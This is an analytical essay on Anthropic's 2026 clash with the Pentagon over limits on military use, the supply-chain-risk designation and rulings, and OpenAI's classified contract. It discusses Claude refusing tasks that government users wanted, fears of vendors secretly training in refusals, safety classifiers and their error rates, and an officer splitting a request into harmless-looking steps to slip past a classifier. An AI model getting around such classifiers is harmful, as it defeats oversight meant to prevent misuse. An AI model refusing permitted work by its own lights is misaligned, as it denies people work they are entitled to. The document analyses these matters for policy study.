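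The structure may have helped indirectly. Investors knew they were buying into a company with a mission, and the Trust had chosen some of the directors, who might otherwise have pressed Amodei to settle. The structure's effect is also hard to separate from the founders' influence, because they designed it. People who left OpenAI to start a safety-minded company would be more likely both to create such a trust and to refuse such a contract.

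Amodei's refusal was mostly culture-based governance, but the written terms made it easier. The two limits were in the terms for military use before Hegseth demanded "any lawful use", so Amodei didn't have to invent a principle under pressure. He also had a text to defend, because the Pentagon had to ask him to delete particular words. Each change it proposed revealed something about what the Pentagon wanted.

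Relying on a founder is risky because a successor who thought differently could accept the terms that Amodei refused, unless the directors objected. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected Anthropic's planned IPO to put growing pressure on its governance. In October, loops expected the IPO to bring special voting rights for the founders. These would protect a founder's decision on a contract, whether to refuse it or sign it.

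### The pledge Anthropic dropped that week

On the day Amodei met Hegseth, Anthropic weakened a different written commitment. Its Responsible Scaling Policy covers catastrophic risks from its models, such as help with making biological weapons, rather than military contracts. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 dropped that general commitment.

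Anthropic's stated reasons (2026) were that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had done little about AI safety, and that one company might be unable to meet the highest security requirements alone. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor).

The new version was weaker in some ways, but it requires Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and, in some circumstances, to let outside experts review it. The company also publishes a list of safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and grades its own progress toward them.

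Nobody has produced evidence that the Pentagon dispute caused the change, and Anthropic would have needed more than a few days to write the policy. The coincidence is still awkward for the structural explanation. Under the previous version of the policy, the board had to approve any change after consulting the Trust. The pause pledge was dropped despite this formal protection, while the military limits survived without any known protection of that kind.

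The difference is probably due to what Anthropic stood to lose by keeping each promise. The pause pledge could have meant stopping work on its main product while its rivals carried on, whereas the military limits meant losing one customer, although Hegseth's threats made the potential loss considerably larger. Each limit also covered a particular use, so Amodei could tell when the Pentagon was asking him to cross it, while Anthropic's own staff couldn't always tell whether a model had reached a capability threshold.

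A written commitment at Anthropic therefore holds only as long as its leaders are willing to accept the consequences of keeping it, though the company usually explains its changes. It announced version 3.0, unlike Google, which didn't mention the deleted list in 2025. But the announcement came on the day the policy took effect, too late for anyone outside the company to object. By the end of May, Anthropic had issued three more versions, according to its list of revisions.

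### What critics say

Anthropic's supporters admired the refusal. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig called the company's statement "a beautiful act of integrity and principle". Critics on the left think these supporters overlook how much military work Anthropic was happy to do.

The limits were narrow. They still allowed the military to use Claude to plan operations, break into foreign networks and analyse intelligence about people abroad. If a human approved each strike that Claude recommended, even after only a quick look, the use would arguably not count as fully autonomous. The surveillance limit protected no one outside the United States except Americans, whereas Google's 2018 principles were framed in terms of international norms and human rights rather than nationality.

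Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026) argues that the national security establishment didn't need to buy Anthropic to gain influence over it. Richard Fontaine, one of the four trustees who elect most of Anthropic's board, runs the Center for a New American Security, a leading national security think tank. He became a trustee in 2025 and had previously worked at the National Security Council and the State Department.

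Fontaine's background makes the Trust a less obvious check on military work, though it doesn't show that he favours whatever the Pentagon wants, and his experience may make him better at spotting a bad contract. Together with the advisory council of former officials, his appointment suggests that Anthropic looked for people who could help it work with the security agencies. There is no sign that it made a comparable effort to recruit opponents of such work. Amodei was open about this preference. His statement of refusal begins with his belief in using AI to defend democracies and lists the military work that Anthropic had been first to do.

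The Pentagon objected that private companies shouldn't set military policy. Before Amodei announced his refusal, its spokesman, Sean Parnell, posted that "We will not let ANY company dictate the terms" of operational decisions, as Fortune (2026) reported. An official told Albergotti that commanders can't run tactical operations "by exception". Voters can remove a president and Congress can withhold military funding, but neither can dismiss Amodei. If he may forbid surveillance that the law allows, another executive could forbid military aid to an ally for reasons that Anthropic's admirers would hate.

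Amodei accepted part of this, writing that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". But he argued that a supplier may decide what it sells. A company that won't make a certain weapon doesn't command the army, which can still buy the weapon elsewhere. This argument is persuasive when there are other suppliers, and Hegseth himself said there were many. It was less persuasive in early 2026, when Claude was the only frontier model on classified systems and, according to insiders who spoke to Axios, competitors might need months to come close. Until they did, a refusal by Anthropic could work much like a veto.

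The Pentagon's argument is weaker on surveillance than on weapons. Citizens have good reason to let elected leaders decide how to fight a foreign enemy, but when the citizens themselves may be the targets, the government has an interest in interpreting its powers broadly. Still, a company's usage policy is a strange place to settle the matter. Albergotti's article cites an argument from the legal publication Lawfare that Congress should write these rules, rather than a defence secretary and a chief executive negotiating them. Amodei's complaint that surveillance law is out of date supports the same conclusion. A law would bind every supplier, whereas Anthropic's refusal covered only Claude, and OpenAI signed an agreement for classified networks the next day.

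## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic and the court rulings

The government tried to shut Anthropic out of federal work altogether, though the Pentagon could have ended the dispute by buying from OpenAI and leaving Anthropic alone. Amodei had offered to help with the switch, and neither side doubted that the military could choose its own suppliers. Anthropic sued in two courts and won in one and lost in the other. The loss matters more to other AI companies, because two of the three appeal judges read the law broadly enough to cover a supplier that limits its product openly and in good faith.

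### From the ultimatum to the removal order

At 3:47 p.m. on Friday 27 February, before Hegseth's 5 p.m. deadline, President Trump posted that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though the Pentagon and some others would have six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred the military's suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

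According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Michael dated his four-page memo on the risk Monday 2 March, one business day after the posts. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. That morning Michael, who was still negotiating with Amodei, sent him new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". On 5 or 6 March (the two courts give different dates), the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all the department's systems within 180 days (by early September). The order also covered defence contractors' work for the Pentagon.

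In its preliminary ruling on 26 March, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) noted that the government had never used this label against an American company. Civilian agencies had obeyed the president within days. The Treasury and the State Department had dropped Claude, and the agency that looks after nuclear weapons had sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

The government later retreated from its broadest threats. Hegseth chose to exclude Anthropic rather than use the Defense Production Act. In court, the government's lawyers conceded that no statute let him forbid contractors from all business with Anthropic. He had still not withdrawn the post by late August. The lawyers also stopped arguing that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation. Michael had called such interference "reasonably likely" in a declaration on 17 March, but he left that claim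 out of his next declaration a week later.

Meanwhile, other officials wanted Anthropic's newest model, Mythos, which is good at finding security flaws in software. On 17 April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on it. According to news reports that the court cited, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos.

### The government's case

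The Pentagon argued in February that elected leaders, not companies, should decide how the military fights. A general with lawful orders to use a weapon doesn't ask its maker for permission. If suppliers could add their own limits, the rules for using force would depend partly on which company had won the contract. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier taking the business and keeping control over lawful uses of something the military depends on.

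Even a limit that nobody enforces can cause trouble during an operation. An officer who urgently needs to search telephone records has no time to find out whether Anthropic would call the search mass surveillance. The officer may avoid the tool, or use it and start a dispute with the supplier. Michael was concerned about such a dispute when he complained about Anthropic's question over Venezuela.

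The government's other argument is that an AI model keeps its buyer dependent on its maker. A missile works much the same way for years, but the Pentagon will want each new version of a model, and the maker's staff decide how to train it. Tests may not reveal everything they did. If a model wrongly refused one request in 10,000, a test of 5,000 random requests would miss the problem about 61 percent of the time. The government said it feared that Anthropic might secretly train its moral judgements into a future version. Anthropic could also add to the two limits it had in February. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

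These are good reasons for the Pentagon not to buy Claude, but weaker reasons for a designation, because they apply to every AI company. The government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque, so its case against Anthropic in particular rested on trust. It could partly explain why it didn't just stop buying Claude. Contractors build Claude into their own products, so the Pentagon could cancel its agreement with Anthropic and still rely on Claude through a contractor.

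### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designation under each one separately. Congress passed the first, Section 3252 of the military code, in 2010 because it feared attacks through imported technology. Anthropic challenged the designation under that law in a federal trial court in California. The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, requires challenges to go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

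| | Section 3252 (2010) | Supply Chain Security Act (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Why the Pentagon acted, in the court's view | Mainly to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
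| Notice to Anthropic | Came too late | Late notice did no harm |
| Result | Designation struck down, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and, five months later, ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The most important claim was that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech. To win on that claim, Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still have won by proving that it would have taken the same measures without the speech.

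Lin drew much of the evidence from the government's own statements. In his post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and of sanctimonious rhetoric. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown during the negotiations, partly because Anthropic was acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The two limits had been in force for about two years. During that time, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance and never recorded a supply chain concern, and nobody mentioned a designation until the dispute became public.

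Lin is less convincing when she infers from a government filing about hidden changes to Claude that Anthropic couldn't have escaped punishment by accepting the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth had threatened to designate the company if it refused them, and it's hard to imagine him going ahead after Amodei had signed. The refusal and the criticism probably both mattered. That is still enough for Anthropic under Lin's test, because the government had to prove that the refusal alone would have led to the same punishment, and the breadth of Hegseth's post makes this doubtful.

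Lin also found that the 2010 law didn't fit Anthropic, because it covers covert sabotage rather than open disagreement over a contract. She reasoned that a company doesn't become an adversary by asking questions or being stubborn. She thought ordinary purchasing rules could have dealt with Claude's use by subcontractors, a problem Michael's memo hadn't mentioned.

The Pentagon had also broken its own procedures. Its regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The law also requires the Pentagon to tell Congress which milder measures it considered and why they wouldn't work, but Hegseth's letters to six committees didn't discuss any. Critics find the same faults in AI companies' internal reviews, where the person judging a contract often has a stake in the result.

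Lin's ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers instead of using Claude, as long as it does so lawfully. She also rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The appeals court had been less sympathetic to Anthropic, refusing on 8 April to suspend the second designation while the case went on. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having a court manage how the military gets AI during a war, according to MeriTalk. Anthropic's support included briefs from 149 former judges, a group of retired senior officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

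At the hearing on 19 May, two of the three judges, Trump appointees Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, asked whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Katsas suggested setting aside the insults and the kill switch, since the Pentagon would still be worried about an unpredictable model. The government could therefore win the case even if the court rejected its most dramatic claims.

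On 25 September Katsas and Rao upheld the designation. Their opinion depends heavily on the word "manipulate", which they took to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, whether or not the motive is bad. They read "deny" just as broadly, to mean declining to grant or allow. On these readings, Anthropic controls the product in a way that denies the user a function, because it trains Claude to refuse some tasks. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as having no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but the test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

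Anthropic answered that it could not reach a model already in place. The majority replied that Anthropic shapes every new version, and that the Pentagon can't use systems that "remain trapped in amber". *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges also noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once blocked tasks that government users wanted. The judges accepted that Hegseth could break with Anthropic completely rather than examine every contractor's use of Claude. They thought balancing the risks was up to the president and the secretary.

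The majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused an essential contract term, not because it supported more regulation of AI. Lin had considered a slightly different question, since she was mostly concerned with Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon's demand rather than its general views on regulation. She was also judging Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic, which are much harder to explain as a disagreement over one term.

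On the question of notice, the majority relied on what happened after the designation. The Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting material on 19 March, the company replied, and Hegseth refused on 3 June to reconsider. Since Anthropic had made its case and failed, the majority thought an earlier chance to respond would have changed nothing. That is a generous view of the reconsideration, because Hegseth had already announced in February, "This decision is final."

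The two rulings don't formally conflict on what the laws mean, since the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower 2010 law. But the second designation was enough to keep Claude out. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* quotes Michael insisting that the company was still a designated risk.

### Henderson's dissent and the petition for rehearing

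Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed about the meaning of "manipulate". Judges often read a general word at the end of a list in light of the words before it. A rule against "stealing, forging or otherwise handling" tickets, for example, presumably doesn't apply to the clerk who sells them. The 2018 law lists sabotage and malicious functions before manipulation, so Henderson concluded that "manipulate" covers only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. She also relied on the law's history, which she took to show that the law was aimed at "nefarious actors". Anthropic had put its limits in a contract and defended them openly.

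Her larger worry was about the consequences of the majority's reading. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, quotes her warning that under that reading, a contractor willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon found unreasonable would pose "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. Any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

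The wording partly supports each side. Congress wrote "an adversary" in 2010 and "any person" in 2018, which suggests that the newer law covers more people. But it needn't cover more kinds of conduct, and Congress kept "sabotage" and "maliciously" in the list. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind. Henderson's reading seems better, because under the majority's definition almost any company that sells software with safety settings manipulates it, and only the secretary's restraint keeps the company from being designated.

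On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, either by the same three judges or by the full court. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse thinks this one is likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that favoured the executive. When he wrote on 20 November, the court had not announced a decision and the designation remained in force.

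### The Pentagon's other suppliers

During the litigation, the Pentagon made itself less dependent on any one company. In May 2026 it reached agreements with eight technology companies for lawful use of their products on classified networks.

Having several suppliers largely solves the problem that the government described in court. If one model refuses a task, an officer can try another, and if one company withdraws, the work can continue. Having several suppliers also makes each company's limits less effective. If each of eight suppliers independently had a 70 percent chance of refusing some use, all eight would refuse only about 6 percent of the time (0.7⁸), so the Pentagon would nearly always find a willing supplier. The eight don't all sell the same thing, so the Pentagon has fewer real substitutes than this calculation suggests. But they also watch one another, and a company has less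 reason to refuse if it knows its rivals will probably agree.

The agreements also weaken the case for keeping the designation. Anthropic could veto very little once the Pentagon had other models on the same networks. The government still worries about Claude inside contractors' products, but it could address that by telling contractors what they may use on military work.

### What the designation cost Anthropic

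Nobody has published a measured total of Anthropic's losses. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The government didn't rebut these figures in the California case, but they are Anthropic's own forecast, made for a lawsuit. Lin's order of 26 March also blocked most of the measures within a month.

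The known losses are smaller. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described one partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, that switched to another company's model for its work with the U.S. Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. Trade associations told the court about terminated contracts and frozen partnerships across the industry but gave no figures.

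The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because her order was protecting the company by then. Still, the growth suggests that a few weeks of public attacks from the president hadn't driven most customers away. The September ruling could do more lasting damage, since contractors can no longer expect the label to disappear soon. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely.

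### What the rulings mean for any lab's written limits

Neither court said that the Pentagon may ignore a limit it has agreed to, so agreed limits still bind it. The rulings matter earlier, when a company decides whether to insist on a limit or give it up. The designation greatly increases what leaders gain by dropping a limit. If "multiple billions" means at least $2 billion, the threatened punishment was at least ten times the $200 million that Anthropic's agreement could have brought in. A board willing to give up the contract might still drop the limit to avoid the punishment.

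Together, the two rulings protect a company's public speech better than its contract terms. If Lin is right, the government may not punish a lab for publicly criticising military AI. But the Pentagon may still exclude that lab for refusing to sign, even from work it does through other companies, if the D.C. Circuit's majority is right. An executive could therefore safely publish an essay against mass surveillance, but keeping a clause against it in the contract could be very expensive for the company.

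The majority's reasoning disadvantages effective limits the most. Anthropic found it nearly impossible to enforce its contract terms on a classified network, so the judges looked to how it trains Claude. A lab that ran its own filters on a military system would fit their definition of manipulation more easily, because it could block a request directly. A supplier would then be safest with a vague limit that it could not enforce and that would protect nobody.

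In practice, the secretary decides when to use this power. He has good reasons not to use it often. The Pentagon wants the best models, and a company that fears the label may decide not to sell to the military at all. Labs can still negotiate limits the Pentagon will accept. But the Pentagon had worked with Anthropic's limits too, until Hegseth demanded their removal. A future secretary could likewise reject limits the Pentagon accepts today.

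## OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI announced its agreement for classified networks late on 27 February 2026, a few hours after Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. It accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic had refused, but said it had kept both of Anthropic's limits and added a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. Whether it kept them depends on a few paragraphs of contract language, most of which repeat existing law, and on safeguards that outsiders can't inspect.

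### From a ban to a classified contract

Until January 2024, OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses of its models. TechRadar reports that, according to several OpenAI employees, the Pentagon used the models while the ban was in place through Microsoft, which had a licence to OpenAI's technology.

The 2024 policy dropped the ban but still prohibited customers from using OpenAI's products to develop weapons or injure people. The company said it wanted to allow some national security work, such as cyber defence. That December it partnered with Anduril, a maker of drones and other weapons, to improve systems that detect and stop hostile drones. OpenAI called the work defensive and consistent with its policy, although a system that shoots down drones is arguably a weapon. The Washington Post reported that some employees questioned the deal on an internal forum.

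In June 2025, OpenAI combined its public sector work under the name OpenAI for Government, and the Pentagon awarded it the first of the prototype agreements. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI bags $200M Pentagon contract to explore defense industry AI applications* (2025), the Pentagon would pay $2 million up front, out of a possible $200 million, for prototypes in "both warfighting and enterprise domains". OpenAI's policy had explicitly prohibited warfare less than eighteen months earlier.

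OpenAI still stayed off classified networks. It later said it hadn't thought its safeguards were ready. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, Zvi Mowshowitz gives the less flattering explanation that OpenAI was happy to let Anthropic carry the burden, though both explanations may be true.

### Three days in February

Altman called Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, on 25 February, the day after Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. They had a rough framework within a day, according to The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*, which draws on reporting by the New York Times and The Atlantic. That week, Altman publicly supported Anthropic's position on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

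On Friday afternoon, just after Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Claude, Altman told an all-staff meeting that an agreement was emerging. *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) reports that employees heard the government would let OpenAI build its own "safety stack", meaning the technical, policy and human controls between a model and its users. If the model refused a task, the government wouldn't make OpenAI force it to comply. Employees also heard that foreign surveillance had been the hardest part of the deal for the company's leaders, who worried about AI-driven spying but accepted that intelligence officers need to watch people abroad.

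At about 10 p.m. Altman was on the phone to Michael, settling the last details. He then announced the deal on X.

OpenAI and the Pentagon were already discussing changes to the prototype contract by early February, which gave the lawyers a starting point. But the terms for classified use seem to have taken only about three days to work out.

### What the published wording adds

OpenAI published an extract from the contract on 28 February and two more sentences on 2 March. It says government rules prevent it from publishing the rest. The table goes through the published wording in order.

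| Subject | What the wording provides | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | The Pentagon may use the system for "all lawful purposes" | Grants what Anthropic refused |
| Autonomous weapons | The system will not "independently direct" them where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | Restates existing rules |
| High-stakes decisions | The system will not take over decisions that need human approval under the same rules | Restates existing rules |
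| Weapons testing | Testing must follow the Pentagon directive of January 2023 | Restates policy, but may outlast a change to it |
| Private information | Intelligence work must comply with the Fourth Amendment, two statutes, an executive order and department directives | Restates existing rules |
| Monitoring Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information, "as consistent with these authorities" | Mostly restates existing rules |
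| Domestic policing | Only where the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts military policing at home, and other laws permit it | Restates existing law |
| Surveillance (2 March) | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" | Probably adds a restriction |
| Bought data (2 March) | No deliberate tracking of Americans, even with commercially acquired data | Adds a restriction |

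The contract's clause on weapons is much weaker than the red line OpenAI announced with it. The red line is "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", with no exceptions, but the contract prohibits this only where another rule already requires human control. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels" of human judgement, which doesn't necessarily mean that a person approves each strike. The contract is also weaker than the third red line, which rules out high-stakes automated decisions, because it prohibits only those that existing rules already reserve for a human.

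OpenAI responds that the contract fixes today's rules in place. Katrina Mulligan, who runs its national security partnerships and used to work for the Army secretary, said the company had accepted the Pentagon's wording but insisted that the contract name the laws that apply. She said the current versions of those laws would still bind the Pentagon even if it or Congress changed them.

The contract's text only partly supports OpenAI's reading. The sentence about testing gives a date for the weapons directive, but the sentence about human control refers only to "Department policy". Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* that Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, thought the contract seemed to hold the Pentagon to existing interpretations of surveillance law. He didn't think it required the Pentagon to keep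 its present policy on weapons. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, written anonymously in consultation with an expert in national security law, is more sceptical. It considers OpenAI's reading highly unusual and notes that the opening permission refers to lawful purposes without any date.

Even if OpenAI is right that its agreement freezes the Pentagon's current rules, that only protects against the Pentagon loosening them. The directive never banned autonomous weapons, so freezing it doesn't enforce OpenAI's red line.

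OpenAI also said the Pentagon had made clear that it considers mass domestic surveillance illegal. But Tech Policy Press argues that the demand for "any lawful purpose" implies the government thinks such surveillance is sometimes legal. The two may mean different things by "surveillance", which is a good reason to define the word in the contract.

### The amendment of 2 March

Critics quickly pointed out that the February text's protection of Americans' "private information" arguably left out the bulk data that agencies can buy from brokers. Some ChatGPT users switched to Claude, which became the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store. Altman went back to Michael to rework the contract, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and by Monday they had agreed on the two extra sentences.

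The new wording is a real concession, because only three days earlier the Pentagon had refused Anthropic's request for a guarantee about bulk commercial data. The wording also goes further than OpenAI's own red line in one respect, since it covers domestic surveillance of Americans even when that surveillance isn't "mass" surveillance. Bullock called it "a significant improvement" but pointed out that it did not address autonomous weapons.

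OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use its services. This exclusion is less firm than it sounds. It doesn't appear in the two sentences OpenAI quoted, though OpenAI says the Pentagon "affirmed" it. OpenAI wrote that serving those agencies would take "a new agreement", but Altman spoke of "a follow-on modification" to the existing contract, which sounds easier to arrange.

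The exclusion probably also doesn't cover U.S. Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, which is not an intelligence agency but has shared its commander with the NSA. Poulson found in procurement records that OpenAI had a $3.5 million contract with Cyber Command when it issued the statement (*OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*).

### Safeguards outside the published text

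OpenAI relies heavily on three protections that don't appear in the published clauses: cloud hosting, its own safety software and cleared staff.

OpenAI argues that cloud hosting rules out fully autonomous weapons, because these would need a model running on the drone or aircraft itself (the "edge"). Astral Codex Ten replies that a model in a data centre can steer a drone remotely, just as a human pilot can. Anthropic had rejected a cloud arrangement for much the same reason. The Decoder adds that the Pentagon is trying to move its cloud computers closer to the fighting, which would make the distinction matter even less. Cloud hosting still rules out using the model in drones that must work without a connection.

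The safety software would include classifiers that refuse requests that seem to cross a red line. Suppose officers send a million requests a month and 100 of them cross a line. A classifier that catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest will flag 90 violations and about 10,000 harmless requests. If it blocks every flagged request, officers will complain that the tool is unreliable. If cleared staff check the flagged requests first, they must read about 110 harmless ones for every violation. The number of cleared staff therefore matters, and OpenAI hasn't published it.

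The Intercept found a clause in the February contract that has OpenAI embed engineers with the military to help it install and use the system. These engineers can work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, which run American military operations around the world. They may notice misuse, but their job is to help the customer. OpenAI says safety researchers will also be "in the loop", which could mean anything from approving sensitive tasks to reading a monthly report.

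The most important unknown is whether the safeguards are permitted to block lawful requests. If so, OpenAI has kept much of the control that the Pentagon refused to leave with Anthropic; otherwise, it is only helping to enforce the law. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, suggested that the safeguards can block such requests, and Altman's remarks to staff suggest the same. OpenAI hasn't published the clause that gives it this right.

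The Pentagon at least considered asking for the opposite. The draft that mentioned "minimal refusal rates" was among the papers The Intercept obtained, though The Intercept had asked only for final contracts and none of the papers was marked as a draft. If OpenAI did get the phrase removed, it won an important concession. But the phrase suggests that the Pentagon sees refusals as a defect and may raise the matter again.

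### A request to analyse bought data

Suppose an army command worried about spies near one of its bases buys the browsing histories and card payment records of two million residents of an American city. An officer then asks the model to profile each resident and rank them by the threat they pose.

Under the February text, the Pentagon would first ask whether the request is lawful. Astral Codex Ten argues that the government can do almost anything with data it has bought, with the main exception of certain phone location records that the Supreme Court protected in 2018. The command could then argue that records anyone can buy aren't "private information". Even if they were, it could say that the monitoring isn't "unconstrained", because it serves a defined purpose and only a few officers can see the results. The critics would therefore expect the contract to allow the request.

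OpenAI disagreed even before the amendment. Mulligan conceded that the company couldn't stop an agency from buying data, but said the contract made a prohibition on mass domestic surveillance "a binding condition of use". The published extract doesn't contain that phrase, so outsiders couldn't verify the claim.

OpenAI has a much stronger argument after 2 March. Profiling two million residents is clearly deliberate monitoring, and the contract now mentions commercially acquired data. A lawyer could still argue that "consistent with applicable laws" limits the prohibition to surveillance that is already illegal. That reading would leave the sentence about commercially acquired data with almost no effect, and courts usually avoid readings that make part of a contract pointless.

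The case is harder if the officer asks the model to search the same data for foreign agents. The model still has to go through everybody's records, but the Pentagon could say that it is deliberately looking for foreigners and sees the Americans' records only incidentally. Intelligence agencies have long relied on this kind of distinction. According to Astral Codex Ten, they are allowed to keep Americans' communications that they pick up while pursuing foreign targets, and they have used "collecting" to mean searching a database rather than filling it. OpenAI would presumably answer that reading two million people's card payments is surveillance of those people, whatever the officer hopes to find. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" allow both interpretations.

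In its published material, OpenAI does not say who would settle the disagreement. Its classifier might block the request, unless the officer split it into steps that each looked harmless. OpenAI's staff could object and eventually end the contract if they noticed, but otherwise the Pentagon's interpretation would prevail.

### Who approved the deal

Altman negotiated and announced the agreement, and he has taken responsibility for how it happened. In a public question session on X the next day, he said the deal "was definitely rushed, and the optics don't look good". He said he had wanted to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and the AI industry before the government tried to coerce or even nationalise a lab. On Monday he told staff the company "shouldn't have rushed" to get the deal out on Friday, and that it had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

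Public accounts don't describe any role for OpenAI's board in the decision. The directors may have discussed it privately, but they had little time for a careful review between Altman's first call and his announcement. The board's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model it considers unsafe, but moving an existing model onto a classified network may not count as a release. OpenAI hasn't said whether the committee considered the contract. Committee member Paul Nakasone, a retired general who ran both the NSA and Cyber Command, would have understood the contract better than most directors, though he is hardly a detached judge of military work.

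OpenAI informed its staff of the agreement rather than consulting them, at a meeting on Friday held hours before the announcement. By then, many employees had already signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, publicly called the additional safeguards "window dressing". Another researcher, Aidan McLaughlin, wrote that he didn't think the deal was worth it. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some staff wanted independent lawyers to read the full contract and explain it to concerned employees. This would have been a cheap way to check the company's claims, provided the lawyers had the necessary clearances.

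At another staff meeting on 3 March, Altman said the company would have little say over operations, according to a source at the meeting. Employees might approve of the strike on Iran and disapprove of the invasion of Venezuela, he said, but "You don't get to weigh in on that." The Pulse of NH reported the source's account in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’*.

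Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics teams since November 2024, resigned on 7 March. Oreskovic (2026) quotes her as saying that AI has an important role in national security. She objected that surveillance of Americans without a court's oversight, and killing by machines without human authorisation, "deserved more deliberation than they got". According to ARY News' *OpenAI Robotics head resigns after deal with Pentagon*, she called this "a governance concern first and foremost" and said that OpenAI had announced the deal before defining its guardrails.

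The amendment supports her criticism. Bulk commercial data had been one of the main obstacles in Anthropic's talks, so OpenAI had good reason to examine the subject before signing. Outsiders identified the gap within a weekend, and OpenAI would probably have found it too with even a week's review. As far as outsiders know, OpenAI had not been given a deadline, as Anthropic had, though Altman could reply that a week later the Pentagon might have chosen another supplier or the dispute might have become much worse.

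### Shoker on vague policies

Shoker, the former head of OpenAI's Geopolitics Team, argues that such gaps reflect more than haste. She says AI companies keep their military policies vague and change them often to preserve "optionality" for their leaders. A vague rule lets a leader sign a contract first and explain afterwards why the work was acceptable, whereas a precise rule would force the leader to turn down the contract or visibly break the rule.

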